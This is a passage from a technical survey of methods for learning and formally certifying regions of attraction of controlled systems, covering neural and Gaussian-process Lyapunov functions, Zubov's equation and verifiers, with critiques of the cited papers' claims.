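|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.27 s | safe | yes |
| 0.90 | 1.01 s | safe | yes |
| 0.99 | 2.24 s | unsafe | yes |
| 1.01 | never | unsafe | no |

The state at 0.99 is mislabeled only until the certified region grows. Once the region reaches 0.9, a trajectory from 0.99 enters it in just 1.22 seconds, so the next simulation labels the state safe.

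### The pendulum experiment

Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque and a linear quadratic regulator as the policy. They trained the network, which has three layers of 64 tanh units, for 18 rounds of ten gradient steps each. To find the true region, they simulated every state on a grid and counted those that returned to the equilibrium.

The final level set follows the outline of the true region and covers most of it. It is larger than the best level sets of the regulator's quadratic function and a sixth-order sum-of-squares polynomial. The polynomial did badly because a sum-of-squares program can't represent the torque limit directly, so Richards and colleagues computed it for a pendulum with unlimited torque and then tested it on the limited one. The result shows how much it matters to fit $v$ to the actual closed loop, but it is weaker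 evidence about how well a sixth-order polynomial could match the region if it were computed for the right dynamics.

The certified level approached 1 but sometimes fell along the way. Near the target, both $v$ and its change over one step are almost zero, so a small training error can make $v$ rise there. A single failing state with a tiny $v$ then excludes nearly the whole region from certification. The large $\lambda$ and the division by $v(x)$ are meant to prevent this. Exempting an initial safe set from the test, as the 2016 theory does, would remove the problem.

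A temporary loss need not matter, because the learner can keep its old regions while the policy stays the same. It can keep even those from discarded versions of $v$, since the union of two regions of attraction under one policy is also a region of attraction.

Working this way can't fix a lack of progress. Gradient descent can get stuck, and Richards and colleagues don't guarantee that the certified region ever reaches the true region of attraction.

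### Why the simulation has to run in a model

The most important states in step 1 lie outside $V(c_k)$, where the learner has no certificate. In simulation, a start at 1.01 produces a diverging trajectory and a label of −1, but a real machine started there would fall. The growth step therefore can't replace safe exploration, and a learner must not run it as physical trials.

The experiment simulates the true dynamics, so the labels and the grid test are exact up to the time limit and the margin. Richards and colleagues suggest using the mean prediction of a Gaussian process when the dynamics are unknown, but they don't test this.

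Some unsafe states would then be labeled safe. For example, a simulation with the prior model from 2016, whose pendulum is too light, could label a pendulum at rest at 40 degrees safe, though the real one would fall from there. Training would lower $v$ at this state to try to include it in the region.

As with a poor value function, such errors make the certified region smaller but not unsafe, provided that the certificate comes from the grid test with the upper bound $u_n$, not the simulation. The mean prediction is good enough for choosing a candidate $v$, but certifying it requires the band.

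### The total cost of returning

There is a function whose level sets have the right shape from the start. Let $\omega(x)$ be a running cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and add it up over the whole journey from $x$:

$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \omega(x(t))\,dt.$$

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, prove under mild conditions that this total is finite exactly at the states in the true region and grows without limit towards the region's edge. Every level set therefore lies inside the region, and raising the level brings the set arbitrarily close to the edge. Most Lyapunov functions lack this property, as *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) also notes.

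For Tedrake's system with $\omega = x^2$, the total cost is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-x^2)$. The level set for $c = 1$ ends at 0.93 and the one for $c = 2$ at 0.991. A network can't learn a function that goes to infinity, so Liu and colleagues learn

$$W(x) = 1 - e^{-\kappa V(x)}, \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

or a similar transformation, and set $W = 1$ where $V$ is infinite. The true region is then the set where $W < 1$. With $\kappa = 2$, Tedrake's system has $W = x^2$, which explains why that simple function could certify every interval short of the full region.

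Inside the region, $W$ satisfies Zubov's equation

$$\dot W = -\kappa\,\omega\,(1 - W).$$

Liu and colleagues train a network to satisfy this equation at 300,000 random states and to equal 1 at states that don't return. Their method requires a known formula for the continuous-time dynamics. The verifier dReal then proves that $W$ decreases along trajectories wherever its value is between a lower and an upper level, and the local proof by linearization covers the states below the lower level. Together, the two proofs give a deterministic certificate.

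They measured how much of the true region of attraction each method certified for the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-dimensional test system. With a stiffness parameter of 1, the network certified 95.64 percent, against 94.17 percent for a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial. With a stiffness of 3, the shares were 85.12 and 70.88 percent. The network's advantage is therefore greater where a polynomial fits poorly. In theory the upper level could approach 1, but the verifier stopped at 0.898 in the first case and 0.640 in the second, because the network only approximates $W$. A larger network would fit better but take longer to verify. Even with two layers of 30 units, verification took 16 minutes in the first case and 7 in the second.

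Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, extend the idea to discrete-time systems with disturbances and forbidden states. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the disturbances lie in a known, bounded set, such as gusts up to a certain strength. At each step, they take the set of all states the system could have reached and assign the step the highest cost of any state in that set, or an infinite cost if the set touches a forbidden state. The sum of these costs over all steps is finite exactly when every possible trajectory converges and avoids the forbidden states.

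For training, Serry and colleagues estimate this total from randomly drawn disturbances, which can miss the worst case, but the verifier checks every disturbance in the set. It starts from a small region already known to be safe and looks for a higher level of $v$ such that, between the two, no state is forbidden and $v$ falls by at least some $\varepsilon$ whatever the disturbance. As with the Lyapunov neural network, training is approximate and the check is exact. Unlike the 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, this one covers persistent disturbances, though the system may then converge only to a small set around the target and not to a single state.

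### Learning the cost with a Gaussian process

Long simulations are one way to obtain the total cost, but each step of the dynamics already contains information about it. With a step cost $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the total cost in discrete time satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(x) - \gamma V(f(x)) = r(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the next state under the fixed policy. Lederer and Hirche (2019), in *Local Asymptotic Stability Analysis and Region of Attraction Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process to find a function that satisfies this equation at a finite number of sampled states.

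The step cost is known everywhere, so it can serve as the measured quantity. If $V$ has kernel $k$, then the difference on the left-hand side has the kernel

$$\tilde k(x,x') = k(x,x') - \gamma k(x,f(x')) - \gamma k(f(x),x') + \gamma^2 k(f(x),f(x')).$$

Ordinary regression with this kernel gives the weights, and $V$ is a sum of kernel terms with the same weights. Each sample needs only one step of the dynamics, which Lederer and Hirche assume are known.

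Without discounting, the Bellman equation makes $V$ fall at every sampled state, including those from which the system never returns. For example, if the next state is $1.1x$ and the step cost is $x^2$, the true total cost is infinite, but the equation with $\gamma = 1$ has the solution $V = -4.76x^2$, which falls as the system moves away from the origin. These low values outside the true region of attraction force the certified level down. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the solution rises along the diverging path, as in the earlier table of discounted value functions. But too low a $\gamma$ also makes $V$ rise at some safe states, and Lederer and Hirche chose 0.9 because it gave the largest regions.

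The learned $V$ is only approximate, so it may not be zero at the target or positive elsewhere. Lederer and Hirche prove a theorem that doesn't require either. It starts from a set $S$ around the target that is already known to be safe, and a set $D$ where $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step. Some states in $D$ may lead to states outside both sets. Let $c$ be the lowest value of $V$ among those outside states. Then every state in $D$ with $V < c$ is safe. From such a state, the next value of $V$ is also below $c$, so the next state can't be outside both sets. Since $V$ is bounded and falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step in $D$, the system must eventually enter $S$.

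Lederer and Hirche also infer from the asymptotic stability of $S$ that the system never leaves the combined set. That doesn't follow, because their definition allows a state in $S$ to leave before it converges. The proof of convergence still holds, but a region of attraction in the sense used here requires an $S$ that the system can't leave.

They find $D$ and $c$ by interval analysis. The Gaussian process models $V$, not the dynamics, so the guarantee is deterministic and does not depend on the model's uncertainty.

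The test system has three state coordinates, and Lederer and Hirche assumed that a ball of radius 0.5 around the target was safe. With 729 samples, their method certified a region with a volume of 2.77, more than five times the ball's volume of 0.52. An earlier method by Bobiti and Lazar, which adds up the cost along simulated trajectories, certified a volume of only 0.59 with four-step trajectories, the longest that were computationally feasible. A cross-section shows that the new region is still smaller than the true region of attraction.

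### An estimate without a decrease check

Zhai and Nguyen (2019), in *Region of Attraction for Power Systems using Gaussian Process*, also treat the total cost $V$ as a Gaussian process, but they use its confidence band as the certificate. They simulate trajectories from a known model of a power system and keep those that return to the target. The sum of squared distances to the target along each trajectory is a noisy measurement of $V$. They start the next trajectory at the state with the highest upper confidence bound on $V$, which favours states that are far out or poorly explored. Let $C$ be the largest sum found on any returning trajectory. The estimated region contains all states where the upper bound on $V$ is at most $C$.

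If the band is right, $V$ is finite at each of these states, so the system returns from each of them. Zhai and Nguyen give this a probability of at least 95 percent. But the theorem behind the band requires $V$ to have a finite norm, and hence finite values, on the whole sampling domain, and $V$ is infinite wherever the system fails to return. The assumption therefore holds only if the domain lies inside the true region, which is what the method is supposed to determine. When a sample fails to return, Zhai and Nguyen remove only that state from the domain and leave its neighbours. They don't check the decrease condition afterwards, so the error goes undetected.

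Zhai and Nguyen used 400 samples for a network with 39 connection points and nine modelled generators. The estimated region had about 23,000 times the volume of a region certified with an energy function. The ratio is large because nine generators have 18 state coordinates, and stretching a region by a factor of only 1.75 in each multiplies its volume by about that much. Zhai and Nguyen call the comparison not entirely fair, since the smaller region is guaranteed. Without a check of the decrease condition, the larger region is better read as a well-informed guess at where to look for a certificate.

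### Piecewise-affine functions from measurements

The methods so far need a model that can predict the next state from anywhere. Khattabi and colleagues' method uses only exact measurements of $\dot x$ at finitely many states, together with Lipschitz constants that bound $\dot x$ at other states. If a component of $\dot x$ is −0.6 at a measured state and its Lipschitz constant is 3, then at any state 0.1 away that component lies between −0.9 and −0.3. At each state, intersecting the intervals from all the measurements gives one interval per component, and together these form a box of possible velocities.

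The Lyapunov candidate $v$ is piecewise affine, so the state space is divided into triangles and $v$ is affine on each. Its gradient $a$ is constant within a triangle, so $\dot v = a^\top\dot x$ is linear in the velocity and takes its largest value at a corner of the box of possible velocities. In two dimensions, four inequalities are therefore enough to ensure that $\dot v$ is negative for every possible velocity at a state. A linear program picks the gradients that come closest to satisfying all of these inequalities at the corners of the triangles. Where it fails, the method takes more measurements and solves the program again. An earlier paper, *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025), also refines the triangles wherever the certificate fails, but handles the uncertainty inside a single optimisation that takes more computation.

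The guarantee is meant to be deterministic, provided that the Lipschitz bounds are correct and a small set around the target is safe. It relies on checking only the corners of each triangle, which is enough if the limits of the velocity box change linearly across the triangle. But these limits have creases where a different measurement becomes the most informative, and a triangle that crosses a crease may contain states with a wider range of velocities than interpolating between its corners would give. Khattabi and colleagues aim for triangles that don't cross creases but relax this requirement in their examples, so $v$ could rise there inside a triangle whose corners all pass the check.

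For a damped pendulum hanging down, the method used 147 measurements and found a region with 49.81 percent of the true region's area. For a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, it used 370 measurements and reached 45.53 percent. In the pendulum example, the decrease condition held at every corner in the whole square under study, so a lack of data doesn't explain the missing half. The level set has to fit inside the square, and although a piecewise-affine $v$ could take almost any shape, the linear program's objective favors a steady decrease, not a large level set.

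These measurements also come from all over the square, including states not yet certified. This is acceptable in a simulator or on a machine that someone can hold in place. If the machine moves freely, the learner would have to take measurements only inside its certified region, as in the learning loop of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

### Verification up to the target

*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* returns to neural networks and known dynamics in continuous time, and closes the hole around the target by design. The Lyapunov candidate is

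$$v(x) = (\phi(x) - \phi(0))^2 + x^\top Px,$$

where $\phi$ is an ordinary tanh network with a single output. The quadratic term keeps $v$ positive away from the target, so the network needs no special weights. It can also include constants, which allows lopsided level sets. The paper names the exclusion of tanh as a drawback of the Lyapunov neural network, but this is a mistake, since tanh is zero only at zero and Richards and colleagues used it themselves.

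The matrix $P$ depends on the network. Near the target, the squared network term is approximately $(w^\top x)^2$, where $w$ is the gradient of $\phi$ at the target. The paper sets

$$P = \alpha P_1 - ww^\top,$$

where $P_1$ solves the matrix equation of the linearised system with $Q = I$. The two contributions of the network cancel, so that $v \approx \alpha x^\top P_1x$ and $\dot v \approx -\alpha\|x\|^2$ near the target, however the training turns out. Bounds on the curvature of the dynamics and of the network then give the radius of a ball in which $\dot v$ is certain to be negative. Outside the ball, dReal checks the cubes around the grid points, so the proof covers every state except the target itself.

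Training maximises the size of the region directly. A grid point counts as certified if $v$ decreases there and at all grid points with a lower value of $v$. The loss is minus the number of certified points, smoothed so that gradient descent can minimise it. This method needs no labels and avoids the weight $\lambda$ that Richards and colleagues had to choose.

The method, with 512 hidden units and a grid of 50 by 50 points, produced larger regions than two quadratic functions did on a reversed Van der Pol oscillator and a second polynomial system. The paper plots the regions but doesn't state their sizes. The plotted region for the oscillator comes close to the true region.

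The construction near the target does limit the shape of $v$ farther out. To keep $P$ positive-definite, the paper chooses $\alpha$ as a factor $\beta > 1$ times $\|W_1\|^2\|W_2\|^2/\lambda_{\min}(P_1)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the network's weight matrices. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1, neither $(\phi(x)-\phi(0))^2$ nor $(w^\top x)^2$ can exceed $\alpha x^\top P_1x/\beta$. It follows that

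$$\Bigl(1-\frac1\beta\Bigr)\alpha x^\top P_1x \;\le\; v(x) \;\le\; \Bigl(1+\frac1\beta\Bigr)\alpha x^\top P_1x$$

at every state. With $\beta = 2$, $v$ stays between half and one and a half times a fixed quadratic function, so the edge of a level set can deviate from an ellipse by a factor of at most $\sqrt3$ between one direction and another. A $\beta$ close to 1 leaves much more freedom, but it also brings $P$ closer to losing its positive-definiteness.

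## Learning the Lyapunov function and the policy together when the dynamics are known

A certified region can contain only states from which the policy brings the machine back, however good the Lyapunov function $v$ is. The region must also be a level set of $v$ inside which $v$ decreases everywhere, and improving the policy often doesn't ease this second limit.

For the pendulum, the chain rule gives

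$$\dot v = \frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}\,\dot\theta + \frac{\partial v}{\partial\dot\theta}\,\ddot\theta.$$

The torque affects only $\ddot\theta$, so no policy can influence $\dot v$ where $\partial v/\partial\dot\theta = 0$. For $v = \theta^2 + \dot\theta^2$, the derivative $\dot v = 2\theta\dot\theta + 2\dot\theta\ddot\theta$ is zero whenever the pendulum is at rest, so the decrease condition fails at rest states away from the target under every policy. For $v = \theta^2 + \theta\dot\theta + \dot\theta^2$, the torque has no influence where $\theta = -2\dot\theta$, but $\dot v = -3\dot\theta^2$ there, which is negative except at the target. At the other states near the target, a suitable torque makes $v$ decrease.

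Suppose a learner starts with the first $v$ and the motor switched off. It can certify a region only by changing both $v$ and the policy, because the first $v$ fails under every policy and the pendulum falls over without torque.

Methods that learn the Lyapunov function and the policy together for known dynamics treat the equations of motion as exact and collect no data on a real machine. They can train on simulated falls, and they need neither a confidence band nor an initial policy already tried on the machine. But if the equations use the wrong mass, a correct proof about them may not hold for the real machine, as with the prior model of 2016.

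### The train-and-falsify loop

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, built an early loop of this kind to find a polynomial control Lyapunov function. Some action can lower such a function at every state except the target. A learner proposes a polynomial, and a verifier looks for a state where it fails. A demonstrator then supplies an action for that state. In the paper's tests, the demonstrator was a controller that plans ahead by optimisation. Each failure rules out a set of candidates, and Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan prove that the process converges. The demonstrator does not need to be trusted, because the verifier checks the result.

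Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used a neural network for $v$ and trained it together with the policy, in continuous time:

1. Set the policy to the linear quadratic regulator and the weights of $v$ to random values.
2. Adjust both by gradient descent so that the Lyapunov conditions hold at a sample of states.
3. Let a verifier search the whole domain for a state that violates a condition.
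4. If it returns one, add that state to the sample and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The quantity that step 2 minimises is the Lyapunov risk,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[\max(0,-v(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot v(x_i))\Bigr] + v(0)^2.$$

Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the function that is zero everywhere. The verifier also requires $v > 0$ away from the target, so it rejects the zero function. However, the states it returns have zero risk too, so gradient descent cannot use them to improve the function. Later methods avoid this problem by requiring a small positive margin in each term, or by using a network that is positive by construction, such as the Lyapunov neural network.

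To enlarge the region, Chang and colleagues add the average of $\|x_i\| - \alpha v(x_i)$ to the risk. Since $\|x_i\|$ doesn't depend on the weights, the term as printed only rewards large values of $v$. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared difference instead, which makes $v$ grow roughly with the squared distance from the target. Such a function has rounder level sets, which fill more of a square domain.

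*Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (2020) learns $v$ for the current policy, updates the policy, and repeats, so the region can grow each round. The classical method it is named after designs a controller from a given Lyapunov function, whereas this one also learns the function. Alternating is easier to organise than a joint search, but it can get stuck at a policy and Lyapunov function like those in the pendulum example, where changing only one of them doesn't help. Starting with a policy that already stabilises the machine near the target avoids this particular problem.

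Searching the whole domain after every round of training is slow. According to *PolarNet* (2026), some later methods therefore look for counterexamples by projected gradient descent. They start from random states, move each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, and project it back into the domain whenever it leaves. This search can miss a violation, so it can guide training but can't replace a final proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses the same method for systems whose equations contain a varying parameter, searching over states and parameter values together.

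*PolarNet* also changes the network so that $v$ has only one critical point. In continuous time, the gradient of $v$ would be zero at any other critical point, so $\dot v = 0$ there and no policy could make $v$ decrease.

### What the excluded ball can hide

Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the search because rounding errors cause false alarms there. They call disturbances of that size physically insignificant.

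Excluding the ball from the check can hide not only rounding errors but also a target that isn't an equilibrium. Take $\dot x = -x + 0.05$ with target $x = 0$ and $v = x^2$. Then $\dot v = -2x^2 + 0.1x$, which is negative except between 0 and 0.05, and a ball of radius 0.1 covers that interval. The candidate passes, although the system settles at 0.05. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the 2020 method has this flaw, because it doesn't force the policy to apply the action that would hold the system at the target.

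A candidate can also pass the search for violations even though every trajectory leaves the domain. For example, if $\dot x = 1$ on the interval from −1 to 1, then $v = 2 - x$ is positive and decreases at every state, but the system still leaves the interval. The search alone doesn't exclude this case, but the definition of a region of attraction by Chang and colleagues does, because it requires a level set that lies completely inside the domain.

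In tests by Lu and colleagues, some candidates that passed were of this worthless kind, and others failed near the target, inside the excluded ball. The ball's radius was 0.2 for the pendulum, which at zero speed is a lean of more than 11 degrees. Over 150 combinations of mass, length and random seed, the 2020 method produced a passing candidate in 55 percent of cases, or 89 percent with a shaping term. Lu and colleagues' method, which excludes no ball, succeeded in 90 percent of cases without the shaping term and 99 percent with it. With shaping, its regions were on average twice as large.

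However, the paper's own check tests the decrease condition on a dense grid without a Lipschitz margin, so it does not prove that the condition holds between grid points. The proposed $v$ is also not guaranteed to be positive, although the paper states that it is positive by construction. It adds $k\log\bigl(1+(\sum_i x_i)^2\bigr)$ to the squared output of a network, and this term is zero wherever the coordinates sum to zero, for example at $(0.5, -0.5)$.

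Li and colleagues correct the policy instead. With $u^*$ for the action that holds the machine at the target and $c$ for the largest action, they use

$$\pi(x) = c\,\tanh\bigl(N(x) - N(0) + \tanh^{-1}(u^*/c)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is a neural network. At the target the first two terms cancel, and the policy applies exactly $u^*$. They also replace the excluded ball with a level set $V(c_1)$. If $v$ falls wherever it lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and no trajectory in $V(c_2)$ can cross the edge of the domain, then every trajectory that starts in $V(c_2)$ enters $V(c_1)$ in finite time and stays there. That is still weaker than convergence to the target. A local proof by linearization could supply the rest.

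### Verifiers in place of a uniform grid

A verifier splits only the boxes of states where its test is inconclusive, as in the adaptive grids of Bobiti and Lazar. It computes each box's bound from the formulas for the network and the dynamics.

Chang and colleagues use dReal, a satisfiability solver for formulas with real numbers. They give it the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, and it returns either that no state satisfies the negation or that some state satisfies it to within a tolerance $\delta$. The first result is always correct. The second may be a false alarm, which lengthens training but can't make a certificate wrong.

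For networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$, one can also use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives $z = 3x - 1$ and the box runs from $x = 0.2$ to 0.4. Then $z$ lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and the unit may be on or off. With a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1, the constraints

$$z = p - s,\qquad 0\le p\le 0.2a,\qquad 0\le s\le 0.4(1-a)$$

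make $p$ equal to the unit's output exactly. If $a = 1$, then $s = 0$ and $p = z$. If $a = 0$, then $p = 0$. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Splitting the box helps, because between 0.2 and 0.3 the input $z$ is always negative and the unit needs no variable.

Bound propagation gives up this exactness for speed. For the same unit, a verifier can bound the output between 0 and the line $(z + 0.4)/3$. It carries such linear bounds through all layers, which lets opposite effects of different units cancel. If the final bound is too loose, it splits the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way and runs on graphics processors.

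The one-dimensional example shows how much a local bound saves. Under $u = -x$, the drop in $v$ over one step is $0.75x^2$. Consider the cell from 0.2 to 0.4, where the drop at the midpoint is 0.0675. A bound has to subtract a margin that covers the rest of the cell, up to 0.1 away:

| Information used | Margin | Guaranteed drop in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope on the whole interval, 1.5 | 0.15 | −0.0825 |
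| Steepest slope in the cell, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.0075 |
| Slope at the midpoint, 0.45, and curvature, 1.5 | 0.0525 | 0.015 |

The true smallest drop is 0.03. The test fails with the global slope, so the verifier has to split the cell, whereas the two local bounds certify the cell without splitting it.

The last row is the first-order bound of Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. For a cell with midpoint $m$ and half-width $w$, a function $\Phi$ with curvature at most $H$ satisfies

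$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(m) - |\Phi'(m)|\,w - \tfrac12 H w^2.$$

The advantage of the first-order bound grows towards the target. If a cell's inner edge is at distance $a$ from the target, the global slope allows a half-width of about $a^2/2$, while the first-order bound allows $a/\sqrt2$. At $a = 0.02$, these half-widths are 0.0002 and 0.014, a ratio of about 70. With four state coordinates and a ratio of 70 along each axis, the first-order bound would need 24 million times fewer cells.

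### Two-stage training with Zubov's equation

Counterexamples are useful for repairing a policy and Lyapunov function that almost work. If the starting pair is poor, the search produces counterexamples faster than the learner can eliminate them. Li and colleagues therefore add an earlier training stage based on Zubov's equation, whose solution $W$ is below 1 exactly on the true region of attraction.

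They use the form

$$W(x) = \tanh\Bigl(a\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Bigr).$$

For Tedrake's system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ with $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, this gives $W = x^2/(2-x^2)$, which reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region, $x = \pm1$. When the policy is also changing, $W$ changes with it, and simulating every trajectory to the end after each update would take too long. The integral splits into two parts:

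$$W(x) = \tanh\Bigl(a\int_0^T \|x(t)\|^p\,dt + \tanh^{-1}W(x(T))\Bigr).$$

A simulation of length $T$ is then enough, because the network's value at $x(T)$ accounts for the rest of the trajectory. Even $T = 0.01$ seconds helped in training.

The equation also guides the choice of training states. Training only on states outside the current estimate could make the region collapse, while training only on states inside it would not push the region to grow. In high dimensions, random samples would fall almost entirely outside the region. For a pendulum on a cart, which has four state coordinates, the final region filled less than 1 percent of the training box. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient search to collect one batch of states where $v$ is below a level close to 1 and another where $v$ is nearly 1.

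The training box starts small and grows, because a fixed box would limit the size of the region however good the policy was. From time to time, the method simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to the farthest states visited by the trajectories that return. It also enlarges the box a little in all directions, because in some systems every trajectory heads straight inward and so would never extend the box.

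The second stage searches between two levels of $v$ for states where $v$ rises, and trains on them. A penalty keeps the level sets from changing much, because the first stage has already shaped them.

The baselines were three earlier joint methods for discrete-time systems. Li and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. The table compares the average volume of their regions with that of the best baseline:

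| System | State coordinates | Best baseline | Two-stage method | Ratio | Check of the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | proof |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | proof |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | proof |
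| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 380 | gradient search |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | gradient search |

The paper gives the range of improvement as 5 to 150,000 times, but the ratios in its results start at 2.3. The largest ratio is for a region that no verifier has proved. In six dimensions, it is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of only about 7.3 along each axis. For the pendulum on a cart, the baseline method succeeded in only one of five runs, and the comparison uses that run.

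Both stages were necessary. For the pendulum on a cart, the first stage alone gave a policy whose simulated trajectories all returned, but no run passed verification. Neither counterexample training alone nor two-stage training with random sampling even passed the simulation test in any run.

To verify the two-dimensional systems, Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN with tight bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid units, which appear in $\dot v$. When their verifier finds a violation near one of the levels $c_1$ and $c_2$, it moves that level past the violating state and keeps everything it has already proved. Each proof took about 3 to 4 seconds, compared with about two minutes to 11 hours for dReal. The paper reports speed-ups of 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest speed-up calculated from the measured times is about 30.

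Verification time rises steeply with dimension. The proof for the pendulum on a cart took 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer for the same system. For the quadrotor in a plane, 58 hours were enough only to show that trajectories can't leave the level set $V(0.2)$. For a quadrotor with 12 state coordinates, a longer gradient search often still found violations, and the evidence for stability comes from more than a million simulated trajectories, which all returned to the equilibrium.

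### Lipschitz networks and higher-order bounds

Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, which are easier to bound. Each hidden layer's output can change by no more than its input does, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ that the user chooses in advance. In principle, this restricts $v$ little, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a small positive number is still a Lyapunov function.

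A chosen $\gamma$ also limits the curvature. For one type of layer and tanh units, whose second derivative never exceeds 0.77, the curvature of a network with $L$ layers is at most

$$0.77\,\gamma^{3/2}(L-1).$$

A similar formula limits the third derivative. With bounds on slopes alone, the number of boxes needed to determine a minimum to within $\delta$ can grow like $(1/\delta)^n$ for $n$ coordinates, but curvature bounds reduce this growth to $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$. For four coordinates, making $\delta$ ten times smaller then multiplies the number of boxes by 100 instead of 10,000. The slower growth holds for smooth functions, and the decrease condition isn't smooth because the policy's output is cut off at the motor's limits. Wei and colleagues therefore expand $v$ and the dynamics separately and use only the Lipschitz constant for the policy.

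The method allows for a disturbance of size up to $\epsilon(x)$, which enters the dynamics through a matrix $G$. The worst disturbance can raise $\dot v$ by $\|\nabla v(x)^\top G\|\,\epsilon(x)$, so without the disturbance $v$ must decrease faster than this. The disturbance may be a gust of wind or an error in the model. Given a certified bound on the model error, for instance from a Gaussian process, the certificate holds for the real machine with the same confidence as that bound.

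Near the target, even a small disturbance can outweigh the decrease in $v$. The certificate therefore excludes a ball around the target, of radius 0.3 for the pendulum, and guarantees only that the machine ends up in a neighbourhood containing that ball. A pendulum at rest on the edge of the ball leans by 17 degrees.

The tests compared the regions with those of the linear quadratic regulator and of the 2020 method, as a share of the state box. The times are for checking the decrease condition with a two-layer $v$:

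| System | Coordinates | Regulator | Method of 2020 | Lipschitz network | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 23% | 29% | 72% | 0.7 s | 16 min in two of four runs |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 51% | 44% | 62% | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.12% | 2.6% | 40% | 1.3 s | 107 s in one of four runs |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 0.19% | training failed | 5.4% | 13 s | over 4 h |
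| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | not stated | training failed | not stated | 8 min | over 6 h |
| Robot arm | 8 | not stated | training failed | not stated | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

With slopes alone, the same program took more than four hours for the pendulum on a cart. But slopes alone were faster for the plain pendulum, at 0.17 seconds, because the better bounds take longer to compute for each box. On the same decrease check, α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds for the plain pendulum and returned no valid bound for the pendulum on a cart.

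The 13 seconds aren't directly comparable to Li and colleagues' 21 hours because the systems, networks and region sizes differ. The region has a volume of about 0.5 for the 13-second result and 306 for the 21-hour result.

### Expanding a region without retraining

The decrease condition must hold wherever one wants to certify, and it can be checked outside the box on which the networks were trained. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use this to enlarge a region after training. They first verify a square box by solving a mixed-integer program for each cell. They then verify successive rings of fixed width around the box until one fails.

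The certified level must be below the lowest value of $v$ that the system could reach outside the verified box in one step. The system then stays in the box, by the same argument Lederer and Hirche use for their region.

The candidates differ in structure. The most successful is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network,

$$v(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

where $G$ is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. This keeps $v$ between $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x\|^2$ and $\tfrac12\nu^2\|x\|^2$, so it is positive away from the target and the verifier has to check only the decrease. The alternatives were convex networks, ordinary networks and a fixed quadratic function, each with its own trained policy. The table gives average areas over five runs:

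| Lyapunov candidate | Pendulum, first box | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, first box | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Best other network | 50 | 256 | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

Expansion took about two minutes for the pendulum and less than a minute for path tracking. On path tracking, the quadratic function ended with a region more than twice the area of the best network's. It may have extended further because a quadratic function has the same shape everywhere, whereas training shapes a network's $v$ only inside its training region.

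More freedom in shape didn't help either. With $\mu = 0.5$, raising $\nu$ from 1 to 16 reduced the expanded pendulum region from 1,511 to 232, although each setting was run with only one seed.

The pendulum in these tests is much easier to control than the 2016 one. Gravity's torque peaks at about 0.74 newton-metres and the motor can apply 6, so the motor can overcome gravity at any angle. The angle also doesn't wrap around. The areas are large because the first box extends to 12 radians, almost two full turns. The certificate applies to a model that uses a simple approximation with time steps of 0.05 seconds, and it excludes a small neighbourhood of the target.

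### A surrogate that is stable by design

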